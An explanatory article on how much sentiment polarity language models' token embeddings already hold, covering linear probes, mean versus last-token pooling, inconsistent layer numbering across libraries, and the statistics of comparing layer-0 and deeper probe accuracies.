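# How much sentiment is already in a language model's token embeddings, and how to tell whether a probe reads words or a computed concept

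## Tokens, embeddings and probes

A sentiment probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal vectors whether a text is positive or negative. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (2026), Leung found that a probe on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, can do this perfectly before the model has computed anything.

Researchers usually train probes to find out where in a model a concept forms, so a perfect score before the first layer has run is a problem. Explaining that score requires knowing what the vectors contain at that stage.

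### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits the text into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with an integer. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare one is split into fragments. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by merging frequent neighbouring symbols until it reaches a chosen size. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), for example, gives a vocabulary size of 131,072 tokens for LongCat-Flash, a large model from Meituan.

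Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in the *embedding table*, a matrix that the model learns in training along with its other weights. LongCat-Flash works with vectors of 6,144 numbers, so a table with one such row per token holds about 805 million numbers. Write E for the table and xₜ for the token at position t, and the lookup is

eₜ = E[xₜ]

The vector eₜ is the *token embedding*. "Wonderful" gets the same one in a rave review and in the phrase "not wonderful".

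A word that the tokeniser splits has no row of its own in the embedding table, so the table has no single place to store its polarity. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked at French text in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. They found sentiment in the intermediate layers but not in the first couple, and suspected that poor tokenisation of French words was the reason.

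A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of blocks (or layers), each with an attention layer followed by an MLP. At each token's position, the model keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*, which starts as the token's embedding. The attention layer and the MLP both take their input from this stream and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

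Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a vector from the stream at every position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream at the position being updated. The weights depend on the tokens' contents, and in GPT-type models a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at one position using no other position. So the word "not" can alter the vector at "wonderful" only through attention.

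Before the first block runs, the sum has only its first term. Each position's vector therefore depends only on the token there and, in some models, its position number, not on any neighbouring word. Elhage and colleagues describe the same limit in a "zero-layer" transformer, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. Because it cannot move information between tokens, at best it can learn how often one token follows another.

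In some recent models, the input to the first block also depends on preceding tokens. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) describe the plain lookup as the conventional input, but their method in *The COUNT* adds a second vector that depends on both the current token and those before it. Other models learn embeddings for n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 31.4 billion parameters in its n-gram embeddings, 46% of its total, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). A model like this can have a table entry for "not wonderful", so a probe could pick up the negation before any attention has run. Anyone testing such a model should probe the single-token lookup separately.

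### Linear probes and depth curves

A *linear probe* takes a vector x from inside the model and turns it into a probability. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each dimension of x, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction, and only the distance of x along that direction affects the prediction. The classifier is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might itself compute the answer from other information in the vector.

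Probing has a longer history in linguistics than in sentiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces its popularity to a series of studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that tested whether one could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

A *depth curve* plots held-out accuracy against depth, using a separate probe fitted at every layer. If the curve starts at chance and climbs, that is evidence that the information became linearly readable in later layers. If it starts at its maximum, the information was already linearly readable at the first layer probed.

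A text has many positions, though, and the probe needs one vector. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), a study of sentiment in Meta's LLaMA models, treats the choice of layer and pooling method as one of two basic design decisions, alongside the choice of classifier. *Mean pooling* averages the vectors of all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes the mean-pooled linear probe as

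f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

for a text of n tokens. Because the probe is linear, averaging the vectors first and averaging the tokens' scores afterwards come to the same thing.

At layer 0, each token has a fixed embedding and therefore a fixed score, w·E[token]. A mean-pooled linear probe averages these scores, so it is a bag-of-words classifier whose output depends on which words occur but not on their order.

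The main alternative is to read a single position, usually the last token, because in a GPT-type model only that position can attend to the whole text. At layer 0 the last token's vector is just the embedding of whatever ends the text, often a full stop. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) gives an example using the special marker that BERT-style models put at the start of every text. The marker's embedding is identical for all inputs, so a classifier on it scored exactly 50% at layer 0. Over layers 1 to 12, its accuracy averaged 95% on the ordinary test set and between 64% and 75% on test sets that differed from the training data.

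For the same sentences, probe accuracy can therefore start at the ceiling with mean pooling and at chance when the probe reads only the last token. The later rise in last-token accuracy may only mean that attention has carried the polarity of "wonderful" to the end of the sentence, which is a real computation but a much simpler one than working out what the sentence means.

Joining vectors end to end instead of averaging them causes the opposite problem. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) describes a small two-layer network that predicted sentence structure from the layer-0 vectors of three adjacent positions. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of hand-parsed sentences, it reached 63.91% F1, a measure of overlap with the correct parse. The joined input contained context even though no single vector did, as the paper acknowledges.

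### Which state counts as layer 0

*Layer 0* here means the model's internal state after the embedding lookup and before any attention or MLP layer has run.

Some models add a position vector to each token embedding before the first block. Google's 2018 model BERT does this, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's model library. GPT-2 does too. In these models, layer 0 normally means the sum of the two vectors. Mean pooling averages the position vectors into one that depends only on the text's length. A probe could exploit that if the positive examples were longer than the negative ones, but it could not exploit word order. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which bring in position only inside attention, so their layer 0 contains no positional information.

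Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, is less of a worry. BERT normalises the sum of the word and position embeddings before the first block, while many other models normalise only inside the block. In both cases, normalisation works on one position at a time and adds no information from neighbouring positions. It can shift probe scores slightly and make a word's contribution depend on its position, but not on the words around it. A write-up should state whether the probe was applied before or after normalisation.

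Layer numbering causes more trouble because libraries do it differently. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page describes a list, `hidden_states`, with one entry for the output of the embeddings and one for each layer, so Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, gives 27 readout points. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the guide to the interpretability library TransformerLens, numbers the blocks from zero, so the output of "block 0" has already been through attention and an MLP.

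| State | Entry in `hidden_states` | Hook name (named readout point) |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding, without any position vector | No separate entry if the model adds position vectors | `embed.hook_out` |
| Layer 0 | `hidden_states[0]` | `blocks.0.hook_in`, formerly `hook_resid_pre` |
| Output of the first block | `hidden_states[1]` | `blocks.0.hook_out`, formerly `hook_resid_post` |

According to Hugging Face, some models normalise their last hidden state before returning it, so the final point on a depth curve may not be comparable with the one before it.

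The text of a paper often doesn't make clear whether "first layer" means the raw embeddings or the output of a block. Tigges and colleagues write of the "first layer" and the "first residual stream layer" of GPT-2 small, but their accuracy table has thirteen rows, numbered 0 to 12, for a model with twelve blocks. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports probes near chance (25%) at "Layer 1" and above 90% at Layer 2, with layers numbered up to 12. If Layer 1 is the output of the first block, as the numbering suggests, attention had already run once and the curve has no layer 0. If it is the embedding output, the jump came in the first block rather than the second. Counting the reported layers usually shows which is meant, because a model with L blocks has L + 1 points to probe, the embedding output and the output of each block.

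### Lexical and composed sentiment

Consider three remarks about a film:

1. The film was wonderful.
2. The film was not wonderful.
3. I walked out after twenty minutes.

*Lexical sentiment* is the polarity a word carries on its own. "Wonderful" is equally positive in the first and second sentences. *Composed sentiment* is the polarity of a phrase or sentence, which depends on how its words combine. It is positive in the first sentence and negative in the other two, although the third has no obvious sentiment word.

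At layer 0, ignoring any position vector, "wonderful" has the same vector in the first two sentences, which differ only in the extra row for "not". A mean-pooled probe could classify the second sentence correctly by giving "not" a strongly negative score, but this would also make its score for "not terrible" more negative. To classify the third sentence, it would have to rely on words like "walked" and "out" appearing more often in bad reviews than in good ones.

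Later layers don't have this restriction. Tigges and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain" and tracked the vectors at "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" along a *sentiment direction*, a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative inputs. All three vectors started on the negative side and crossed to the positive side in later layers.

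### Present, built or used

The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that researchers have taken a high probe score as a sign of a good representation, or of information that is readable or extractable, and that some have thought a linear probe reveals features the model itself uses. These three claims need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the signal is *present*, meaning that a probe can recover the label from the vectors of texts it was not trained on. A good layer-0 score, with suitable controls, is enough to support this claim.

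The model *built* the signal if its attention and MLP layers, while processing this text, produced a separation that was not already in the embeddings learned during training. High accuracy at layer 15 does not establish this. Information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a probe halfway up the model may be picking up the original embedding. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with layer 0.

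The model *uses* the signal only if the signal affects its output, which a probe alone can't show. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a general problem for probing, which relies on correlation between activity and the world, not on the activity's role in later processing. Testing for use requires an intervention such as *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from another input and checks whether the prediction changes.

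A model can use sentiment information that its layers did not compute. For example, an attention head near the top of the model could take the polarity of "wonderful" almost unchanged from its embedding and use it to change the prediction. The layers might also compute a sentence's sentiment in a form that a probe reads easily but that has no effect on the next word.

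## Why positive and negative words are already separated in the embedding table

A language model's embedding table starts out as random numbers, and training adjusts it for one task, usually predicting the next token of ordinary text. Positive and negative words end up separated in the table because the separation helps with that task, even though nobody labels them as positive or negative.

### How prediction training stores polarity

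The underlying idea, called the *distributional hypothesis*, is that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) credits it to Harris in 1954 and Firth in 1957, among others.

A language model has two places to apply this. Besides the embedding table at the input, it has an output table, also with one vector per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final vector h at the current position with every output vector u and turns the products into probabilities:

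p(w | context) = exp(h·u_w) / Σᵥ exp(h·uᵥ)

Training then changes each output vector a little. With a step size η, the simplest version of the update is

u_w ← u_w + η (y_w − p(w | context)) h

where y_w is 1 if w really was the next token and 0 otherwise. If "terrible" turns up where the model gave it a low probability, its output vector moves towards h, the vector for that context. "Dreadful" and "awful" follow many of the same contexts, so their vectors get similar pushes. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, prove the limiting case. If two words are equally likely in every context, an optimal model gives them identical output vectors, provided the context vectors span the whole space.

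In a GPT-type model, the input table learns from the text that follows each word, because the row for "terrible" can only affect predictions of what comes after it. A hotel review that has just used "terrible" is more likely to go on to mention a refund than a recommendation. The lookup is also the model's only way to tell two words apart. If "wonderful" and "terrible" had the same row, the layers would compute the same thing from both, and the model would predict the same continuation. Training therefore tends to separate their rows. It doesn't have the same effect on "terrible" and "dreadful", because similar text follows both.

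Bertolotti and Cazzola also offer a theorem about input vectors, for a simplified model with one attention layer, but it is much weaker. It limits the distance between two interchangeable words' rows to twice the norm of a matrix that contains those rows. Under the usual matrix norms, any two rows of that matrix satisfy the limit. So the case for the input table rests on the informal argument above and on measurement.

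Neither argument requires polarity to lie along a single direction, but there is a plausible reason it might. The layers apply matrix multiplications to the embedding, so if all negative words share a component in one direction, the same weights can handle all of them.

### Close together and still separable

One objection to this explanation is that opposites fit into the same sentences, so if similar contexts produce similar vectors, opposites should lie close together. A film can be "good" or "bad", and both words can follow "very" or come before "idea". Bertolotti and Cazzola give the example of a glass that is half "empty" or half "full", and they count antonyms as words with similar meanings, though to a lesser extent than synonyms.

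They can lie close together and still be easy to separate. Here are four words with invented three-dimensional embeddings:

| Word | Used to evaluate things | Related to food | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| bad | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| delicious | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| disgusting | 5 | 3 | −1 |

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way. It is 24/26, or about 0.92, for "good" and "bad", but about 0.86 for "good" and "delicious". Each of the four words is closest to its opposite, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest word would get them all wrong, while a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) classifies them correctly.

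The two measures disagree because cosine similarity takes in everything about the vectors, while the probe looks only at one direction. Suppose two vectors share a component of length C and differ only by +a and −a along a direction at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is

(C² − a²) / (C² + a²)

which gets closer to 1 as C grows. The gap between them along the polarity direction stays at 2a. Real embeddings don't have a coordinate reserved for polarity, but rotating the whole space changes neither the cosines nor whether a linear probe can separate the words.

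GPT-2 small's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 60 words, including a random one. Separating a short list of positive and negative words is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings encode sentiment. It is more informative to test the direction on words that weren't used to find it.

### When input and output share one table

*Weight tying*, which means using a single table for both input and output, is common in smaller models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 is tied and Pythia is not. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4B parameters and untied from 8B.

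In a tied model, the row for "terrible" serves as both an input and a prediction target, and the second role seems to shape it more. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model. They fitted a linear map from one table to another, then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The tied table's similarity was 0.719 to the untied model's output table and 0.525 to its input table. For GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied), the figures were 0.637 and 0.507. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the gradient reaching the table in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. They had only one training run per setting, and the two OLMo versions used different releases of the training data, but the tied table was closer to the output table in both pairs of models.

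A layer-0 probe on Gemma 3 1B reads vectors that training has shaped largely as prediction targets, while one on Pythia reads vectors shaped only as inputs. Tied tables like Gemma's might separate polarity less well, since "good" and "bad" are both likely after "The film was" and differ more in what follows them. This is a guess, because neither Lopardo and colleagues nor Bertolotti and Cazzola measured sentiment.

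Untied input tables also change slowly. After 20,000 training steps, the input vectors of untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. An early checkpoint of an untied model could therefore have much less polarity at layer 0 than the finished model.

### Polarity in older word vectors

Researchers found polarity in word vectors before transformers existed. Methods such as word2vec trained a small network on words and their neighbours to produce one fixed vector per word. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) asked in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* whether they could concentrate the sentiment in such vectors into a single number.

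Their method uses a list of words labeled positive or negative to learn a rotation of the embedding space. The rotation is meant to put words with opposite labels far apart along one coordinate and words with the same label close together. Rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't add polarity that the original vectors lacked. Each word's value on that coordinate then serves as its sentiment score, even if the word had no label.

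Rothe and colleagues tested the scores on a 2015 competition task, which was to rank words and phrases by how positive they were. They measured agreement with the human ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their single coordinate reached 0.654, compared with 0.626 for the competition's winner. For Twitter, the ten most positive words included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the labelled list contained no hashtags.

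They also tried the same method on word frequency, but it did much worse, with a tau of 0.361 for English. Their explanation is that infrequent words can occur in frequent contexts, whereas negative words are likely to occur in negative contexts. This fits the distributional account, in which the vectors store a property well when a word shares it with its surroundings.

### Language model embeddings and human ratings

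Unlike word2vec, a language model has many layers that could compute polarity later, so its embedding table might not need to hold this information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares the tables of current models with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

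For every scale, they collected ten pairs of antonyms and looked up the embedding of each word. They then averaged the normalised differences:

d = (1/10) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

Subtracting one antonym's embedding from the other's cancels what they have in common, so the method works even though "good" and "bad" lie close together. In the invented example above, "good" minus "bad" is (0, 0, 2). A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and d.

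Across 301 words and 28 scales, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The relationships were similar but moderately weaker in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Squaring the correlations shows that the table accounts for between about a tenth and a half of the variation in the ratings. This test is harder than the one on which a probe scores perfectly, because it measures degrees rather than two classes, includes many words with no strong polarity, and uses directions that the researchers never fitted to the ratings. However, rated words such as "slow" and "calm" also name the ends of scales, so they may have helped define the directions on which they were scored.

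Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the words' scores on all 28 scales. The first three components accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variation, and the first was good versus bad in all three Gemma models, as it was in the survey. The choice of scales partly explains this, because scales like kind–cruel and sick–healthy are themselves evaluative. Still, the researchers took their words from a decades-old survey that was not specifically about sentiment, so the result is stronger evidence than it would be for a list of film-review adjectives.

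In the same study, whitening the embeddings, which rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction, cut the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. A trained linear probe could undo the rescaling by adjusting its weights, but a cosine score has no weights to adjust. Anyone scoring words by cosine should therefore report whether they whitened the vectors first.

In a final experiment, they moved a word's embedding along one of the 28 directions and asked the model to place the word on a different scale. In the 1B model, the answers shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely related pairs of scales. A word's position in the table can therefore affect the model's output, at least for a direct question about that word.

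In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked at the middle layers of Llama 3 models. They used prompts such as "Define the word" and averaged the resulting internal vectors. Correlations with the survey ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8 on 32 scales. The difference between 0.7 and 0.8 can't be attributed to the layers alone, because the model family, the number of words and scales, and the way of building the vectors also changed. At most, the comparison suggests that a good part of the correspondence is already in the embedding table.

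### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues used a much narrower vocabulary. They ran PCA on the GPT-2 small embeddings of what they describe as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives (their appendix lists 31 and 24) and plotted the first two components. The positive adjectives fell on one side and the negative ones on the other. Adjectives left out of the PCA separated the same way, as did verbs such as "loved" and "hated". The original adjectives were chosen to be strongly positive or strongly negative, so it is unsurprising that they differ mainly in polarity. The verbs are better evidence that the embeddings separate words by sentiment.

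They also compared five methods of finding a sentiment direction, all using adjectives in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". To check the directions on ordinary text, they scored tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and kept those with the most extreme scores.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Cosine similarity to mean difference | Accuracy on extreme tokens |
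|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one | 1 | 80% |
| K-means | Sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels, then joins the centres | 0.83 | 78% |
| PCA | Takes the direction of greatest variation, without using labels | 0.95 | 81% |
| Logistic regression | Takes the weights of a linear probe | 0.99 | 89% |
| Distributed alignment search | Learns a direction along which swapping values between inputs changes the predicted word | 0.87 | 86% |

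Of the five directions, the two least similar, from k-means and distributed alignment search, had a cosine similarity of 0.73. A random direction never exceeded 0.024 with any of the five. Methods with quite different aims, two of which used no labels, evidently produced much the same direction.

The accuracies are harder to interpret. They cover only the top and bottom 0.1% of tokens by score, where any sentiment direction should be most accurate. In a separate plot of the full range of scores for the k-means direction, neutral words filled the middle. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers, with what the paper calls "only a cursory human sanity check". It also saw about 20 tokens of surrounding text, so it could have marked "wonderful" as negative in a sentence that negated it. Logistic regression scored nine points higher than mean difference even though the two directions are almost identical,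 which suggests that differences of this size between methods may be mostly noise.

The cosine similarities and accuracies also come from the paper's ambiguous "first layer", so attention and an MLP may already have run. An appendix table does include results for layer 0, where a k-means direction fitted to adjectives classified unseen adjectives with 100% accuracy and verbs with 83.3%. Every adjective and verb score for GPT-2 small is a multiple of one twelfth, so the test sets were probably very small. For adverbs, in sentences about how a traveller walked, layer 0 accuracy was 50% in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which is no better than guessing if the two classes were balanced. The adjective direction therefore does not work for every part of speech at layer 0, although a direction fitted to adverbs might have worked.

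All of these results concern whether the direction is there. The paper's patching experiments test whether the model uses it.

### Where one row per token falls short

Kozlowski and colleagues had to leave out 59 of the survey's 360 words because those words were not single tokens. Their correlations therefore don't cover such words, which tend to be rarer. If a tokeniser split "lacklustre" into "lack", "lust" and "re", a mean-pooled probe would average the scores of three fragments whose vectors were learned from all the other words and phrases they appear in. The follow-up by Kozlowski and Boutyline could use all 360 words because it took its vectors from the middle layers, by which point attention could have combined the pieces.

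Splitting words into several tokens probably causes much of the trouble with other languages too, as Tigges and colleagues suspected of French in Pythia-2.8b. Rothe and colleagues, who had a vector for every whole word and separate vectors and labelled lists for each language, did find sentiment in French, so French words are evidently no obstacle in themselves. On test words, their tau was 0.544 for French, 0.563 for Spanish, 0.580 for Czech and 0.654 for German. The result for a language depends on whether the tokeniser keeps its words whole and how much text in that language the model has trained on. Rothe and colleagues attribute their weaker result for French than for English to a smaller training corpus.

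Words whose polarity depends on the subject are a harder case because changing the tokeniser can't help. "Unpredictable" is usually praise for a plot but criticism of brakes, yet it has the same embedding row in both cases. Training makes that row a compromise between the word's uses, weighted towards the common ones. Rothe and colleagues could partly avoid this by training separate vectors on Twitter and on news, whereas a general-purpose language model has one table for all text. The most negative words included "delays" and "foul" in their news list and "spam" in their Twitter list.

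The word lists in these experiments can hide the problem. Tigges and colleagues label test adjectives such as "modern", "crisp" and "warm" as positive, and "ancient", "flat" and "rough" as negative. Those labels are reasonable for the films their template describes. But a probe that learned them at layer 0 would give "flat" the same negative score in a review of a television with a flat screen.

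## Measuring how much sentiment a probe finds at layer 0

A list of adjectives can show that an embedding table separates positive words from negative ones, but not how much that separation helps classify whole texts. To measure this, the researcher chooses labelled texts, decides which positions the probe will read, fits the same kind of probe at every layer, and reports the accuracy at layer 0 alongside that of the best layer, with the uncertainty of both.

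### Choosing the texts

Most experiments use either templates or natural reviews. A template such as "The film was ADJECTIVE" changes only one word, so the layer-0 score mainly shows whether the embedding table separates the chosen adjectives. Natural reviews also contain plot summary, mixed opinions and irony, which make a perfect score much less likely.

The two classes should have the same number of texts, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the texts should be similar in length across classes. Different versions of a text should be kept together in the training set or the test set, because a probe trained on one version can classify the others more easily.

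### What a mean-pooled probe computes

The usual readout for whole texts is mean pooling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, averages BERT's token vectors for each film review and fits one linear probe per layer. At layer 0, such a probe averages fixed token scores, s_v = w·E[v]. If token v occurs c_v times in a text of n tokens, the probe's output before the logistic function (the *logit*) is

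z = b + Σᵥ (c_v / n) s_v

The text enters this formula only through its word frequencies, c_v / n, as in any bag-of-words classifier.

An ordinary bag-of-words classifier can set each word's weight independently, but the probe computes every token's score from the same w. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so 768 adjustable numbers determine about 50,000 scores. Raising the score of "wonderful" also raises the scores of tokens with similar embeddings. The probe therefore can't give each word an arbitrary score, but it can give "glorious" a sensible score without having seen it in training, whereas a bag-of-words classifier has no trained weight for a word missing from its training texts.

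Here is a short review with invented scores:

| Token | The | plot | was | thin | but | the | acting | was | wonderful | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −3 | −2 | −20 | −4 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 44 | 0 |

The scores for the ten tokens add up to 20, so their average is 2. With b = −1.5, the logit is 0.5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.62. "The acting was thin but the plot was wonderful" gets the same result because it contains the same tokens.

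Suppose we add the sentence "I saw it with my brother on Tuesday evening." and its ten tokens, including the full stop, all score 0. The total is still 20, but the average falls to 1, the logit to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. The predicted label changes even though the reviewer's opinion is the same. This is one reason to match the lengths of positive and negative texts.

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* compares six ways of pooling token vectors, including the largest and smallest value in each dimension and a weighted average in which a token's weight depends on the mean of its own vector. At layer 0, all of them except the last-token readout ignore word order. Of these, the ones that aren't plain averages are harder to interpret, because the probe's score is no longer an average of fixed token scores. A non-linear classifier has the same drawback even on the plain average, since it can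 respond to a combination such as "not" together with a negative word.

### Reading only the last token

If every prompt ends in the same token, a last-token probe at layer 0 receives the same input for every text, like the probe on BERT's start marker. It therefore gives every text the same label, so its accuracy on a balanced test set with k classes is exactly 1/k, however powerful the classifier.

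Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, got almost exactly this result. They trained small two-layer networks to sort Reddit comments into six emotions and "neutral", using the last token's vector. At layer 0, accuracy was 14.32% for Qwen3-4B and 14.36% for LLaMA 3.2-3B, while random guessing among seven classes would give 14.29%. A quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy was 63.6% and 73.6%, respectively. The most likely explanation for the layer 0 result is that the chat template ended every prompt with the same token.

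Zhang and Zhong included layer 0 as a baseline for how much emotional signal exists without context. A last-token readout can't measure that, because at layer 0 it ignores every other word in the comment. Words alone can carry a good deal of emotional signal. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 54.6% on a different dataset with ten emotion categories, where chance was 10%.

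The same readout can also produce a perfect score at layer 0. If the prompts are "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible", with no full stop, the last token is the adjective. A write-up that uses a last-token readout should therefore state which token the prompts end in.

### Fitting and comparing the layers

A fair depth curve uses the same texts, split and type of classifier at every layer. Using the same strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting, can make the comparison unfair. Vectors in the residual stream often grow longer with depth, and longer vectors produce the same logits with smaller weights. An identical penalty would then restrict the probe more at layer 0 than at layer 20. Rescaling each layer's features to the same variance largely removes this problem. Another option is to tune the penalty separately for each layer, using only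 the training texts.

Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 27 readout points of Gemma 3 1B had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one got 46 or more of 48 test prompts right. Neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always favours the best layer over layer 0.

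*From Encoding to Generation* avoids this by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training texts, training on some of them and testing on the rest in rotation. This selected layer 11, with an average accuracy of 65.6%. The probe then scored 63.6% on texts that had played no part in the choice, which makes 63.6% the figure to report.

Since both probes classify the same texts, the comparison should be paired. Let p be the number of texts that only the later layer's probe gets right, and q the number that only the layer-0 probe gets right. On N texts, the difference in accuracy is (p − q)/N, and its standard error is approximately

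√(p + q − (p − q)²/N) / N

For example, with N = 1,000, p = 60 and q = 30, the later layer is 3 points better, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points.

### What 48 correct answers can establish

Leung published the Gemma 3 1B result on a personal blog in June 2026. The 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts were fixed templates filled with positive and negative adjectives, balanced between the classes. None of the sentiment words in the test prompts appeared in the training prompts. Leung mean-pooled the vectors and fitted a logistic regression at each of the 27 readout points.

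The probe classified all 48 test prompts correctly at layer 0 and at almost every later layer. In the deepest layers, it made one or two errors, for an accuracy of about 0.96 to 0.98. Leung gives layer 0 as the best layer, but most later layers tied with it.

A perfect score on 48 prompts doesn't establish a true accuracy of 100%. If the true accuracy is a, the probability of 48 correct answers in a row is a⁴⁸, assuming that the prompts are independent. The lowest accuracy that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

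a = 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.94

So the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 94%. Raising it to 99% would take 299 correct answers in a row.

But the prompts are not independent, because they share templates and possibly adjectives. At layer 0, the words of a template add the same amount to the score whichever adjective fills the gap, so two prompts with the same adjective in different templates are nearly the same test. Leung doesn't report how many different adjectives the 48 prompts contain. If there were 24 and each counted as one test, the lower bound would be 88%, and with 12 it would be 78%. Even 78% is far above chance, so the finding that layer 0 separates these adjectives still holds, though the experiment can't show whether the separation is perfect.

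Leung's companion code uses synthetic data by default and loads the real model only when run with the `--real` option.

### Natural reviews in four diffusion models

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) report results for natural reviews in *Steering Without Breaking*, a study of diffusion language models. These models start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. The study covers MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), Dream (7 billion) and LLaDA (8 billion).

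The researchers ran each of 2,000 IMDb film reviews through the model three times, with half of the tokens masked at random. They then fitted logistic regressions to the mean-pooled vectors, with five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Blocks | Accuracy at "layer 0" | Best accuracy | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 12 | 80.9% | 84.7% | 8 |
| SEDD | 12 | 81.5% | 83.2% | 11 |
| Dream | 28 | 88.5% | 98.2% | 17 |
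| LLaDA | 32 | 86.4% | 98.1% | 23 |

It is unclear whether this "layer 0" is the embedding output. The probes read activations "from every transformer layer", and the layer numbers end at 11, 27 and 31, one lower than they would if the embeddings were counted as layer 0. This suggests that layer 0 is the output of the first block. Yet Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger models' higher starting accuracy to their "richer input embeddings", which would make sense only if layer 0 were close to the embeddings. It is safest to assume only that these accuracies come from the first block's output or earlier. If attention had already run, accuracy on the embeddings themselves could be lower than the reported figures.

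The masking hid about half of each review's sentiment words, so a layer-0 probe would probably do better on the intact reviews. The cross-validation, however, may have inflated the probe's score. Zhou and colleagues say they stratified the folds by class, but don't mention keeping the three copies of a review together. If the copies were in different folds, the probe could have recognised a test review from the film or actor names in a copy it had trained on.

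The gains for Dream and LLaDA are too large to be sampling noise. SEDD's gain of 1.7 points is less certain, because with 2,000 different reviews, each of its two accuracies has a margin of error of about ±1.7 points, although a paired comparison could be more precise. SEDD's accuracy also fell to 77.8% at layer 4 before it rose, so some of its early layers made sentiment harder for a linear probe to read.

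### The curves for Llama models

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* covers three of Meta's instruction-tuned models and three sets of film reviews, SST-2, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. Its depth curves have no point for the token embeddings. The paper defines the vector for layer l as the state after that block's attention and MLP, so its layer 0 is the first block's output. The sizes of its trimmed models, which end at the best layer, confirm this. The 8B model trimmed to layer 0 has 743 million parameters, but its embedding table has about 525 million (128,256 tokens times 4,096 numbers). The other 218 million match the size of one block.

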